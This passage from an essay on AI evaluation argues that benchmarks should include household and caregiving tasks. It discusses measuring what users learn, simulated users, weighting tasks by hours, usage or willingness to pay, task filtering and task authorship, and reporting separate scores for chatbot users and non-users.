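Zhou and colleagues propose a test for this kind of situation. They want evaluators to ask whether a person gets support through a new diagnosis, instead of questions such as "Can the model name the stages of cancer?" In their example, which they call sensemaking, a sudden illness or other event limits someone's mobility. The person has to research medical information, coordinate logistics and change daily routines, all in an unfamiliar field.

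The model receives a profile of the person and a request. In the example, someone having surgery in a week asks how to adjust their routines beforehand to limit discomfort and the risk of injury. Over several turns, the model might outline a plan, take account of what the person says, look up information and teach the person gradually, as a tutor would. Evaluators could check factual accuracy and also ask whether the person felt in control, understood the topic better and learned strategies for similar problems.

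This is a sketch, so two teams could run very different tests from it. The table lists the main decisions the sketch leaves open, with an invented answer to each.

| Decision | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Participants | 400 adults who seldom use chatbots and have never cared for someone after surgery |
| Starting information | An invented father's discharge notes and a family calendar |
| Comparison group | Half of the participants, using a search engine and a hospital leaflet |
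| Measure of understanding | Ten questions about his care, marked by a physiotherapist |
| Measure of lasting learning | A different care problem two weeks later, without the chatbot |
| Safety rule | A plan that could injure him scores zero |

The measure of understanding matters most, because a model could get high ratings from people by being pleasant. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, but ten laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Ten raters with an average age of about 25 are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is a good reason to test what people know as well as ask how they feel.

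### Measuring the change in a person

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, extend the argument to generative AI in general. They want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Suppose the daughter reads ten descriptions of a patient and must decide which need a call to the clinic. She gets five right on her own and eight with a chatbot, so the chatbot's immediate utility is +3. Three months later, she gets four right on a similar test without it. Its lasting utility is −1, perhaps because she has stopped learning the signs herself. Mondal and Bhardwaj would report both numbers separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide harm to one group.

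Whether the −1 matters depends on what the person wants. For a student, losing a skill defeats the purpose of the tool. A carer may be happy never to learn how insurance appeals work, as long as the chatbot is available for the next one.

They collect 28 cases in which a system scored well but did badly on what mattered. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's validation, but outside researchers found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

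This case supports their argument less than it first seems to, because the sepsis model was not generative AI and both results measure the model's performance alone, first on the developer's data and then on another hospital's. A better model-only test would have revealed the problem without measuring what any doctor did. None of the 28 cases comes from housework or family care. Bean and colleagues' study is more direct evidence, because the models and scenarios stayed the same and only the person's involvement changed.

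### What it costs to score people

Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the objection about cost by arguing that harm costs more than testing. This argument is persuasive for advice about medicines, but much less so for dinner plans. The costs are also larger than they may appear.

People vary in how carefully they read, how worried they are and what they already know, so their test results are noisy. Suppose 40% of carers make the right decision with an old model and 45% with a new one. A study would need about 1,530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At $15 an hour, the minimum that Zhou and colleagues paid, paying each participant for half an hour would cost about $23,000, excluding recruitment and marking. A model-only test such as HelpMeOut costs a tiny fraction of that. Recruiting people who avoid chatbots would cost more, since few of them are on Prolific.

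Real carers would also have to share a relative's medical details with researchers, and the relative may not have agreed. Using an invented patient avoids this problem, but a participant who reads about a stranger's leg isn't frightened or tired, and has no memory of how the patient looked the day before.

Results go out of date quickly too. LifeVal's table includes five OpenAI models released within ten months, so a model could be replaced before a three-month study of carers using it ends. Findings about people should last longer than findings about models. If readers stop reading after two lines this year, they will probably do so next year, and developers can use that finding without repeating the whole study.

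### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a second language model play the person. The tester gives it a role, such as a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes, and it talks to the model under test. The tester can then run thousands of conversations overnight without paying participants.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier because they gave all the relevant details early and rarely expressed annoyance. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A person might start with "I need help with a return", while a simulator gives a name, email address and order number.

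That difference would matter even more in care, where the person may not know that the missing fact is important. The participants in this study were themselves playing a role, and the researchers caution that their results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer, with success rates varying by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A test that relied on simulators could therefore miss problems that affect these speakers.

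Simulators may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often the models succeed. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users' rankings closely matched people's, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This also seems a sensible compromise for household tasks.

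People who don't use chatbots will be harder to simulate than regular users. Developers can compare a simulated regular user with real conversations, but usage logs contain nothing from people who have never used a chatbot. Someone would first have to record non-users trying the tools, including those who type slowly or give up halfway.

### When the model's score is enough

A model-only score is enough when the model's output is the finished job and someone can check it. For example, a tester can check whether a school form is complete, a monthly budget adds up, or an appointment is in the clinic's system. How well the user understands the budget software doesn't affect the total. Testers still need realistic requests, without the note of extra facts that came with LifeVal's tasks.

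Scoring the model alone is also enough for advice where a mistake would do little harm, such as ideas for using up leftover vegetables. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept benchmarks for tracking capabilities when the stakes are low.

For symptoms, medicines and lifting, a model-only test is enough to reject a model but not to show that people can rely on it. If a model's output lists slow-release painkillers as safe to crush, testers can tell that the answer is dangerous without a trial with carers. If the output includes the right warning, they still need to find out whether people notice it. They could run the model-only test on every release and the study with carers only after major changes, such as adding questions for the user before any advice.

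A grader can't judge the result of some care tasks without the other person there. A daughter may ask how to calm her father when he wakes confused at night, or how to persuade her brother to take a turn caring for him. A grader can use a rubric to check that the suggestions are kind and sensible, but whether they work depends on how her father and brother respond.

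## How should the tasks in an evaluation suite be chosen?

If a developer divided 100 tasks among everyday activities by how much time people spend on them, about five would concern caring for others. If the developer divided them by how much people would pay for help, 19 would. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. Any set of weights favours some people over others, so it is best to collect enough tasks in each area of life to score it separately, and to show how the overall score changes with the weights.

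Anyone building an evaluation suite has to decide whose lives it should cover, which list of activities to use, how much weight to give each activity, which tasks to drop as impractical or unsafe, who writes the remaining tasks and how to report the results. Early decisions limit later ones. For example, if the list of activities leaves out unpaid care, changing the weights can't add it.

### Whose lives, and which list

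The time people spend giving care varies widely with age. In 2025, Americans aged 35 to 44 averaged 1.32 hours a day caring for and helping others, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, while those aged 75 and over averaged 0.23 hours. A suite based on the older group's hours would contain very little care, although many people of that age receive it. The survey counts care as an activity of the person who gives it. If a daughter cooks and tidies for her father while he watches television, his diary might show only the television. To represent him as well, a developer would need tasks such as explaining his exercises in plain words or helping him complain about an aide who keeps arriving late.

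Wang and colleagues recommend choosing activities that either cover a wide range of work or fill known gaps. Adding more tasks of the same kind does neither. In their audit of agent benchmarks, the thousands of tasks in the shopping test WebShop fell under two job families, while the 214 tasks in AssistantBench, another web test, fell under ten.

A benchmark could cover all 23 job families and still include no unpaid care, so a suite for home life needs a list of activities like the American Time Use Survey's. Yang and colleagues, who used time-use surveys to build LifeVal, acknowledge that such surveys may miss newer tasks. One example might be working out whether a voice message from a grandson who says he needs money is an AI fake. A survey designed decades ago has no code for this task, but people can mention it in interviews.

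### How GDPval uses wages

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used pay to choose tasks for OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care and finance. Within each sector, they ranked occupations by total pay (roughly the number of workers times their average salary) and kept the top five or so that were mostly digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

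To find out which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers had GPT-4o label every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. For example, a home health aide might have four tasks, with these invented weights: bathing a client (0.9), lifting (0.9), cooking (0.7) and keeping records (0.8). Only keeping records is digital, so the digital share is 0.8 ÷ 3.3, or 24%, and the occupation would be excluded.

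Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Pay therefore determined which occupations were included, but higher-paid occupations did not get more tasks. To score a model, other professionals compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

This is a sensible way to choose tasks for studying how AI might affect paid office work, as Patwardhan and colleagues set out to do. It favours people in large or well-paid occupations and gives unpaid work no weight.

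The work left out is worth a great deal. The National Partnership for Women & Families' *Unpaid Caregiving in the U.S. Valued at More Than $1.1 Trillion* (2025) estimates what Americans' unpaid care would cost if someone paid for it, and attributes about two-thirds of it to women. The organisation campaigns on this issue, but the work of Google economists Iscenko and colleagues implies a larger figure for household work and childcare together. They value a 5% saving in the time people spend on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare and repairs at about $149 billion a year, which would make all of that work worth about $3 trillion a year, as much as GDPval's 44 occupations earn.

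A developer could correct the omission by assigning a wage to unpaid work, as both estimates do. But at the $12.02 an hour used for Google's figure, an hour spent settling a confused parent at night would still count for only a fraction as much as an hour of legal drafting. The low rate reflects what the labour market pays for such work, which may be a poor guide to how much families need help with it.

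### Four other sources of weights

| Source of weights | What it captures | Whom it favours | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and employment | Work that someone pays for | People in large or well-paid occupations | Unpaid work counts for nothing |
| Hours | Paid and unpaid activities that fill the day | People with time-consuming routines | Eating outweighs care |
| Usage logs | Requests people already make | Frequent users | Non-users count for nothing |
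| Willingness to pay | The value of help, even with rare tasks | People with more money | A poor family's urgent need may be worth few dollars |
| Stated priorities | What people consider important | Whoever the survey reaches | People may not want AI help with what matters most to them |

Hours have the advantage of including unpaid work, but the totals depend on how the survey counts two activities done at once. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that adults who live with a child under 13 spend an average of 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while mainly doing something else, such as cooking or watching television. Also counting those hours as childcare would greatly increase its weight, but would include time spent watching television while a child plays in the next room.

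Usage logs show real behaviour, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or imagination. But a model's past quality affects what people ask it next. If a chatbot gives poor advice about dementia, carers stop asking, and the share of such requests falls. A suite weighted by the logs would then drop the tasks that could have revealed the problem. A developer can stop heavy users from dominating by giving each user equal weight, but people who send no messages still have a weight of zero, which no correction factor can change.

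Asking people how much they would pay for help with a task can identify rare but important tasks, and non-users can answer too. But a dollar means more to some people than to others. For example, one respondent might pay $900 for help finding a nanny and $100 for help with a benefits claim, while another, who has much less money, might pay $10 and $40. Adding up the dollars gives the nanny search 87% of the weight. Converting each person's answers to shares of their own total before averaging gives it 55%. LifeVal adds up the dollars, with extreme answers capped.

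It is also unclear how well such answers reflect real value. Yang and colleagues compared their rankings with household spending, the wages of related occupations and how people said they felt during each activity. These measures accounted for only about 40% of the variation (R² of about 0.4). The researchers take this as a sign that willingness to pay captures something the other measures miss, such as the long-term consequences of managing money well. Some of the mismatch could equally be noise from people guessing the price of a product that doesn't exist.

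Choosing tasks by what people say is important to them is the most direct way to include non-users' views. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, each person picked three tasks, so dividing the percentage of a group that picked each kind of task by three gives the number of such tasks in a suite of 100. Using the percentages implied by the published statistics, a suite based on non-adopters' priorities would have about 17 tasks in physical labour and 13 in caring for others, compared with about four and eight for adopters. But people may not want AI help with the tasks they consider important.

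### Dividing 100 tasks

To make the weights easier to compare, the table divides a suite of 100 tasks about life outside paid work in three ways, according to hours, Google's usage logs and LifeVal's survey.

| Activity | By hours | By usage | By willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities | 17 | 13 | 29 |
| Caring for others | 5 | Under 5 | 19 |
| Government services | 0 | Under 3 | 3 |
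| Everything else | 78 | About 80 or more | 49 |

The hours column is based on the 11.65 hours a day that the average American spends on activities other than sleep and paid work. Household activities take 1.99 of those hours, or 17%, and care takes 0.64, or 5%. Government services take so little time that they get no tasks. In 2005 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics put them at about 0.01 hours, or roughly half a minute, on an average weekday. Eating and drinking, at 1.21 hours, would get ten tasks, twice as many as care. If the column included sleep and paid work, sleep alone would get 38 tasks.

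For the usage column, excluding work conversations raises household activities' share of Google's conversations from 11% to 13%. Iscenko and colleagues don't give exact worldwide shares for care or government services, but each of the smaller categories has less than 2% of all conversations, and care spans two of them. Government services get only a task or two because Americans spend almost no time on them, so even asking about them nearly 20 times as much as those hours would predict produces few conversations.

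The last column shows the tasks divided in proportion to LifeVal's national totals. Government services, for example, account for $46 billion of the $1,746 billion total, so they get three tasks.

These columns aren't exactly comparable. LifeVal's household row includes services that a household buys, such as repairs, which the time-use figures count as purchases. The published hours for care include travel, such as driving a child to the doctor, but Google and LifeVal put travel in a separate category. The usage figures are worldwide, while the others are American.

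LifeVal's care row also leaves out some care. Yang and colleagues merged managing one's own money with managing someone else's, so the daughter's work on her father's bills no longer counts as care. Phone calls to care providers are in a separate row and account for part of $64 billion. A difference of one or two tasks between columns is therefore not meaningful, but these mismatches can't easily explain the gap between five and 19.

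Whichever column a developer prefers, its weights are a poor guide to how many tasks to write in each area. With three tasks on government services, a model that either passes or fails each one can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. With 19 care tasks, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Writing 100 tasks in each area would reduce that to about 10 points, and the developer could apply the weights when calculating the total.

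The American Time Use Survey devotes half of its interviews to weekend days so that the weekend figures are accurate, and its statisticians then reduce the weight of those interviews to two-sevenths of the total. An evaluation suite could likewise contain as many care tasks as coding tasks without implying that the two matter equally.

### What the filters remove

Developers then drop tasks that they can't run, can't mark or don't consider safe. The first version of GDPval leaves out physical tasks and those that require personal information, communication between people or a lot of knowledge that is hard to write down. These exclusions make a benchmark of office work easier to build, but they would remove most of the tasks from a benchmark of care work. For example, arranging a father's care for the week requires his medical details, several phone calls and the ability to tell when he is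 pretending to be fine.

Filtering also changes the weights without anyone deciding to. The willingness-to-pay column gives 19 care tasks and 81 others. If filtering removes ten of the care tasks because they need a conversation with a relative, and eight of the others for various reasons, 82 tasks remain and care's share falls from 19% to 11%. The PAIR researchers similarly lost many household requests that their simulator couldn't run.

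A developer can prevent this by replacing each dropped task with another from the same category. If no suitable replacement exists, the developer can report the dropped task's weight as untested, so that readers don't take a good score on nine easy care tasks as a measure of care work as a whole.

A developer might drop tasks that seem unsafe, such as questions about medicines, for fear of encouraging people to rely on the answers, but people will ask these questions anyway. It is better to test the model on them with an invented patient and give it full marks when it correctly refers the person to a pharmacist.

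### Who writes the tasks

GDPval required its task writers to have at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Fewer than 10% of applicants were accepted. These criteria are a good way to find a competent lawyer, but they would exclude a woman whose main experience is ten years of looking after her father, because that work brings no promotions. A physiotherapist can write an excellent task about getting him out of bed, but his daughter is more likely to know that he refuses help before breakfast and that any plan that ignores this will fail.

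Wang and colleagues also recommend realistic tasks, which people with experience tend to write. Many automatic task generators produce simplified fragments of work. Across the benchmarks in the audit, 27% of tasks needed only one skill and about a third needed four or more. Finding a home aide takes at least four: searching, budgeting, checking references and getting two brothers to agree. Testing those skills separately wouldn't show whether a model could use the budget to narrow the search.

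Interviews are the simplest way to involve people who wouldn't apply to write tasks. In need-finding interviews, researchers ask people about their difficulties, then turn those difficulties into tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from existing benchmarks and changing the content. A set of factual questions could cover pensions for retired teachers, or ask what AirDrop is on behalf of someone who has just heard the word. A test of website use could include filing taxes with free software. These changes take little work because the scoring method already exists.

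The researcher still decides what the interviewee meant. If the daughter says that nights are the worst part, the researcher might write a task about planning a sleep schedule, when the daughter may have meant that she can't sleep because her father gets up and falls. Showing her the draft task and its rubric would let her correct the mistake.

Participatory design goes further by giving the people concerned a share of the decisions. A group of carers might choose which tasks to include, decide what a good answer looks like and veto any task that portrays their relatives as a nuisance. This takes longer than interviewing, and a dozen carers can't represent everyone who cares for someone. Participatory design is most useful for writing rubrics, where outsiders are likely to miss what matters, and less useful for setting national weights, which need a large sample.

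### Reserving seats on a jury

People who write and judge tasks will disagree, and a majority vote lets the largest group win every time. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative for software that classifies online comments as abusive or acceptable. The person in charge chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for instance six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with labellers who fit that description, predicts from past labels how each would vote on a new comment, and combines the votes. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up to get a stable result.

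When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data implied. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of judges matters. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there is no neutral answer key for whether a comment is abusive.

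Zhou and colleagues propose jury learning as a way to give non-adopters more influence over training data. Gordon and colleagues built the method to label comments, but a developer could also reserve seats for particular groups when choosing benchmark tasks. For example, a panel of 12 people, six of whom never use chatbots, could vote on which proposed tasks to include in a suite.

Real panellists would be better than predicted ones here, because a system can predict non-users' votes only if it has learned from enough non-users, and they are scarce on sites such as Prolific. With too few, the same people would fill the reserved seats repeatedly. Whoever assigns the seats also keeps a lot of power, because a different panel can produce a different answer. Publishing the panel's make-up at least lets others object to it.

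Consulting people can also exploit them. Zhou and colleagues warn that careless use of participatory methods can reinforce existing inequalities. Carers already do a lot of unpaid work. If a company spends an afternoon learning how the daughter manages her father's illness, uses what she says to improve a product and sends her a gift card, she has given away expertise that the company would have paid a consultant for.

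Fair pay is the obvious remedy, and it has precedents. GDPval reports paying its experts well, and LifeVal's writers worked as professional contractors who could withdraw at any time. A company that pays lawyers properly for legal tasks has no good reason to pay carers only what survey respondents get. Participants should also see the results and have some say in how the company uses the accounts they give, because accepting payment doesn't mean they wanted the product to exist.

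### Two groups and one average

Even a well-chosen suite can mislead if the report contains a single number. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on writing and technology tasks and 0.5 on planning care. Users give the two areas weights of 80% and 20%, while non-users give them 40% and 60%. These weights are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones:

score for users = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

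score for non-users = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The average of the two is 0.74. A rival model that scores 0.7 on writing and technology and 0.8 on care would get 0.72 for users and 0.76 for non-users, which also averages 0.74. A table with one number per model would show a tie, even though users would do better with the first model by 10 points and non-users would do better with the second by the same margin.

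The average also doesn't show where improvement would help. Raising the first model's care score by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the users' score and 0.06 to the non-users'. A developer who takes weights from usage logs sees only the users' score, and would reasonably work on writing instead, because the same improvement there adds four times as much to that score.

The non-users' score of 0.66 is accurate only if the model answers them as well as it answers the people who wrote the test. If non-users type shorter or vaguer requests, their real score could be lower, and changing the weights wouldn't show this. Priorities also differ within each group. A non-user who lives alone, for example, may have no interest in care planning. The developer should therefore also publish the separate task scores, 0.9 and 0.5, so that readers can apply weights that suit their own lives.

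Scores for long errands need even more detail. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring intermediate steps, because a final pass or fail doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In the search for a home aide, separate checks could record whether the model found qualified people, kept to the budget and arranged interviews at times when both brothers were free. A family could then use a model that does well on the first two checks and arrange the interviews themselves.

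### Objections to adding household tasks

Developers may train their models for the new tests, which could raise scores without much benefit to people at home. This has happened with other benchmarks, and OpenAI already uses LifeVal to guide its work. But preparing for a test can also bring improvements that help users outside the test. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 extra instructions to check its files carefully, which raised its win rate on GDPval by five percentage points. The instructions also removed stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs.

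A gain on the suite matters if it carries over to tasks that the developer hasn't seen. GDPval publishes 220 tasks and keeps the other 1,100 private, which makes it possible to check this. If a model improves on public care tasks but not on hidden ones written by different carers, the improvement is mostly specific to the public tasks.

The expense of expert grading is a harder problem. GDPval's experts took over an hour on average for each comparison, and the main results used nine comparisons per task for each model. For 220 tasks, that comes to nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work to grade one model. The automatic grader was far cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. It was less reliable on OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was also an OpenAI model. A developer could use automatic grading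 for most household tasks and expert grading for those where a mistake could injure someone, such as tasks involving medicines or lifting.

Privacy is harder to protect at home than in an office. LifeVal's writers agreed to share their ChatGPT histories, and the project replaced identifying details with invented ones. But a carer's history also contains many details about other people. A daughter caring for her father can consent for herself, but he may not know that she has described his memory lapses to a chatbot. Removing his name may not be enough to hide his identity if he has a rare illness and lives in a small town.

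Leaving out every task with personal information, as GDPval does, would protect privacy but exclude care work. Invented households are a better compromise. A writer can keep the structure of a real problem, such as caring for a man who lives alone, takes blood thinners and hides his falls, while changing the illness, the family and the town. This makes the tasks somewhat less realistic, because a writer who changes many details may also remove the odd ones that made the problem hard.

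The strongest objection concerns suites with a different purpose. A test of whether a model can help attack a power grid has to concentrate on rare and dangerous requests, however few people would ever make them. Hours, usage and dollars are not sensible weights for such a test. If a developer added 95 household tasks to five cybersecurity tasks and averaged the results, good scores for meal plans could hide an alarming change in the model's ability to attack computer systems. The five rows of cybersecurity results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are therefore not evidence that the company gave cybersecurity too much weight.

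The case for including household and care tasks applies to suites that are used to support claims about general usefulness. A company that sells a coding tool can reasonably test it on code alone, but one that advertises help with everyday life needs to test its product on everyday tasks, including care tasks if the advertising mentions families.
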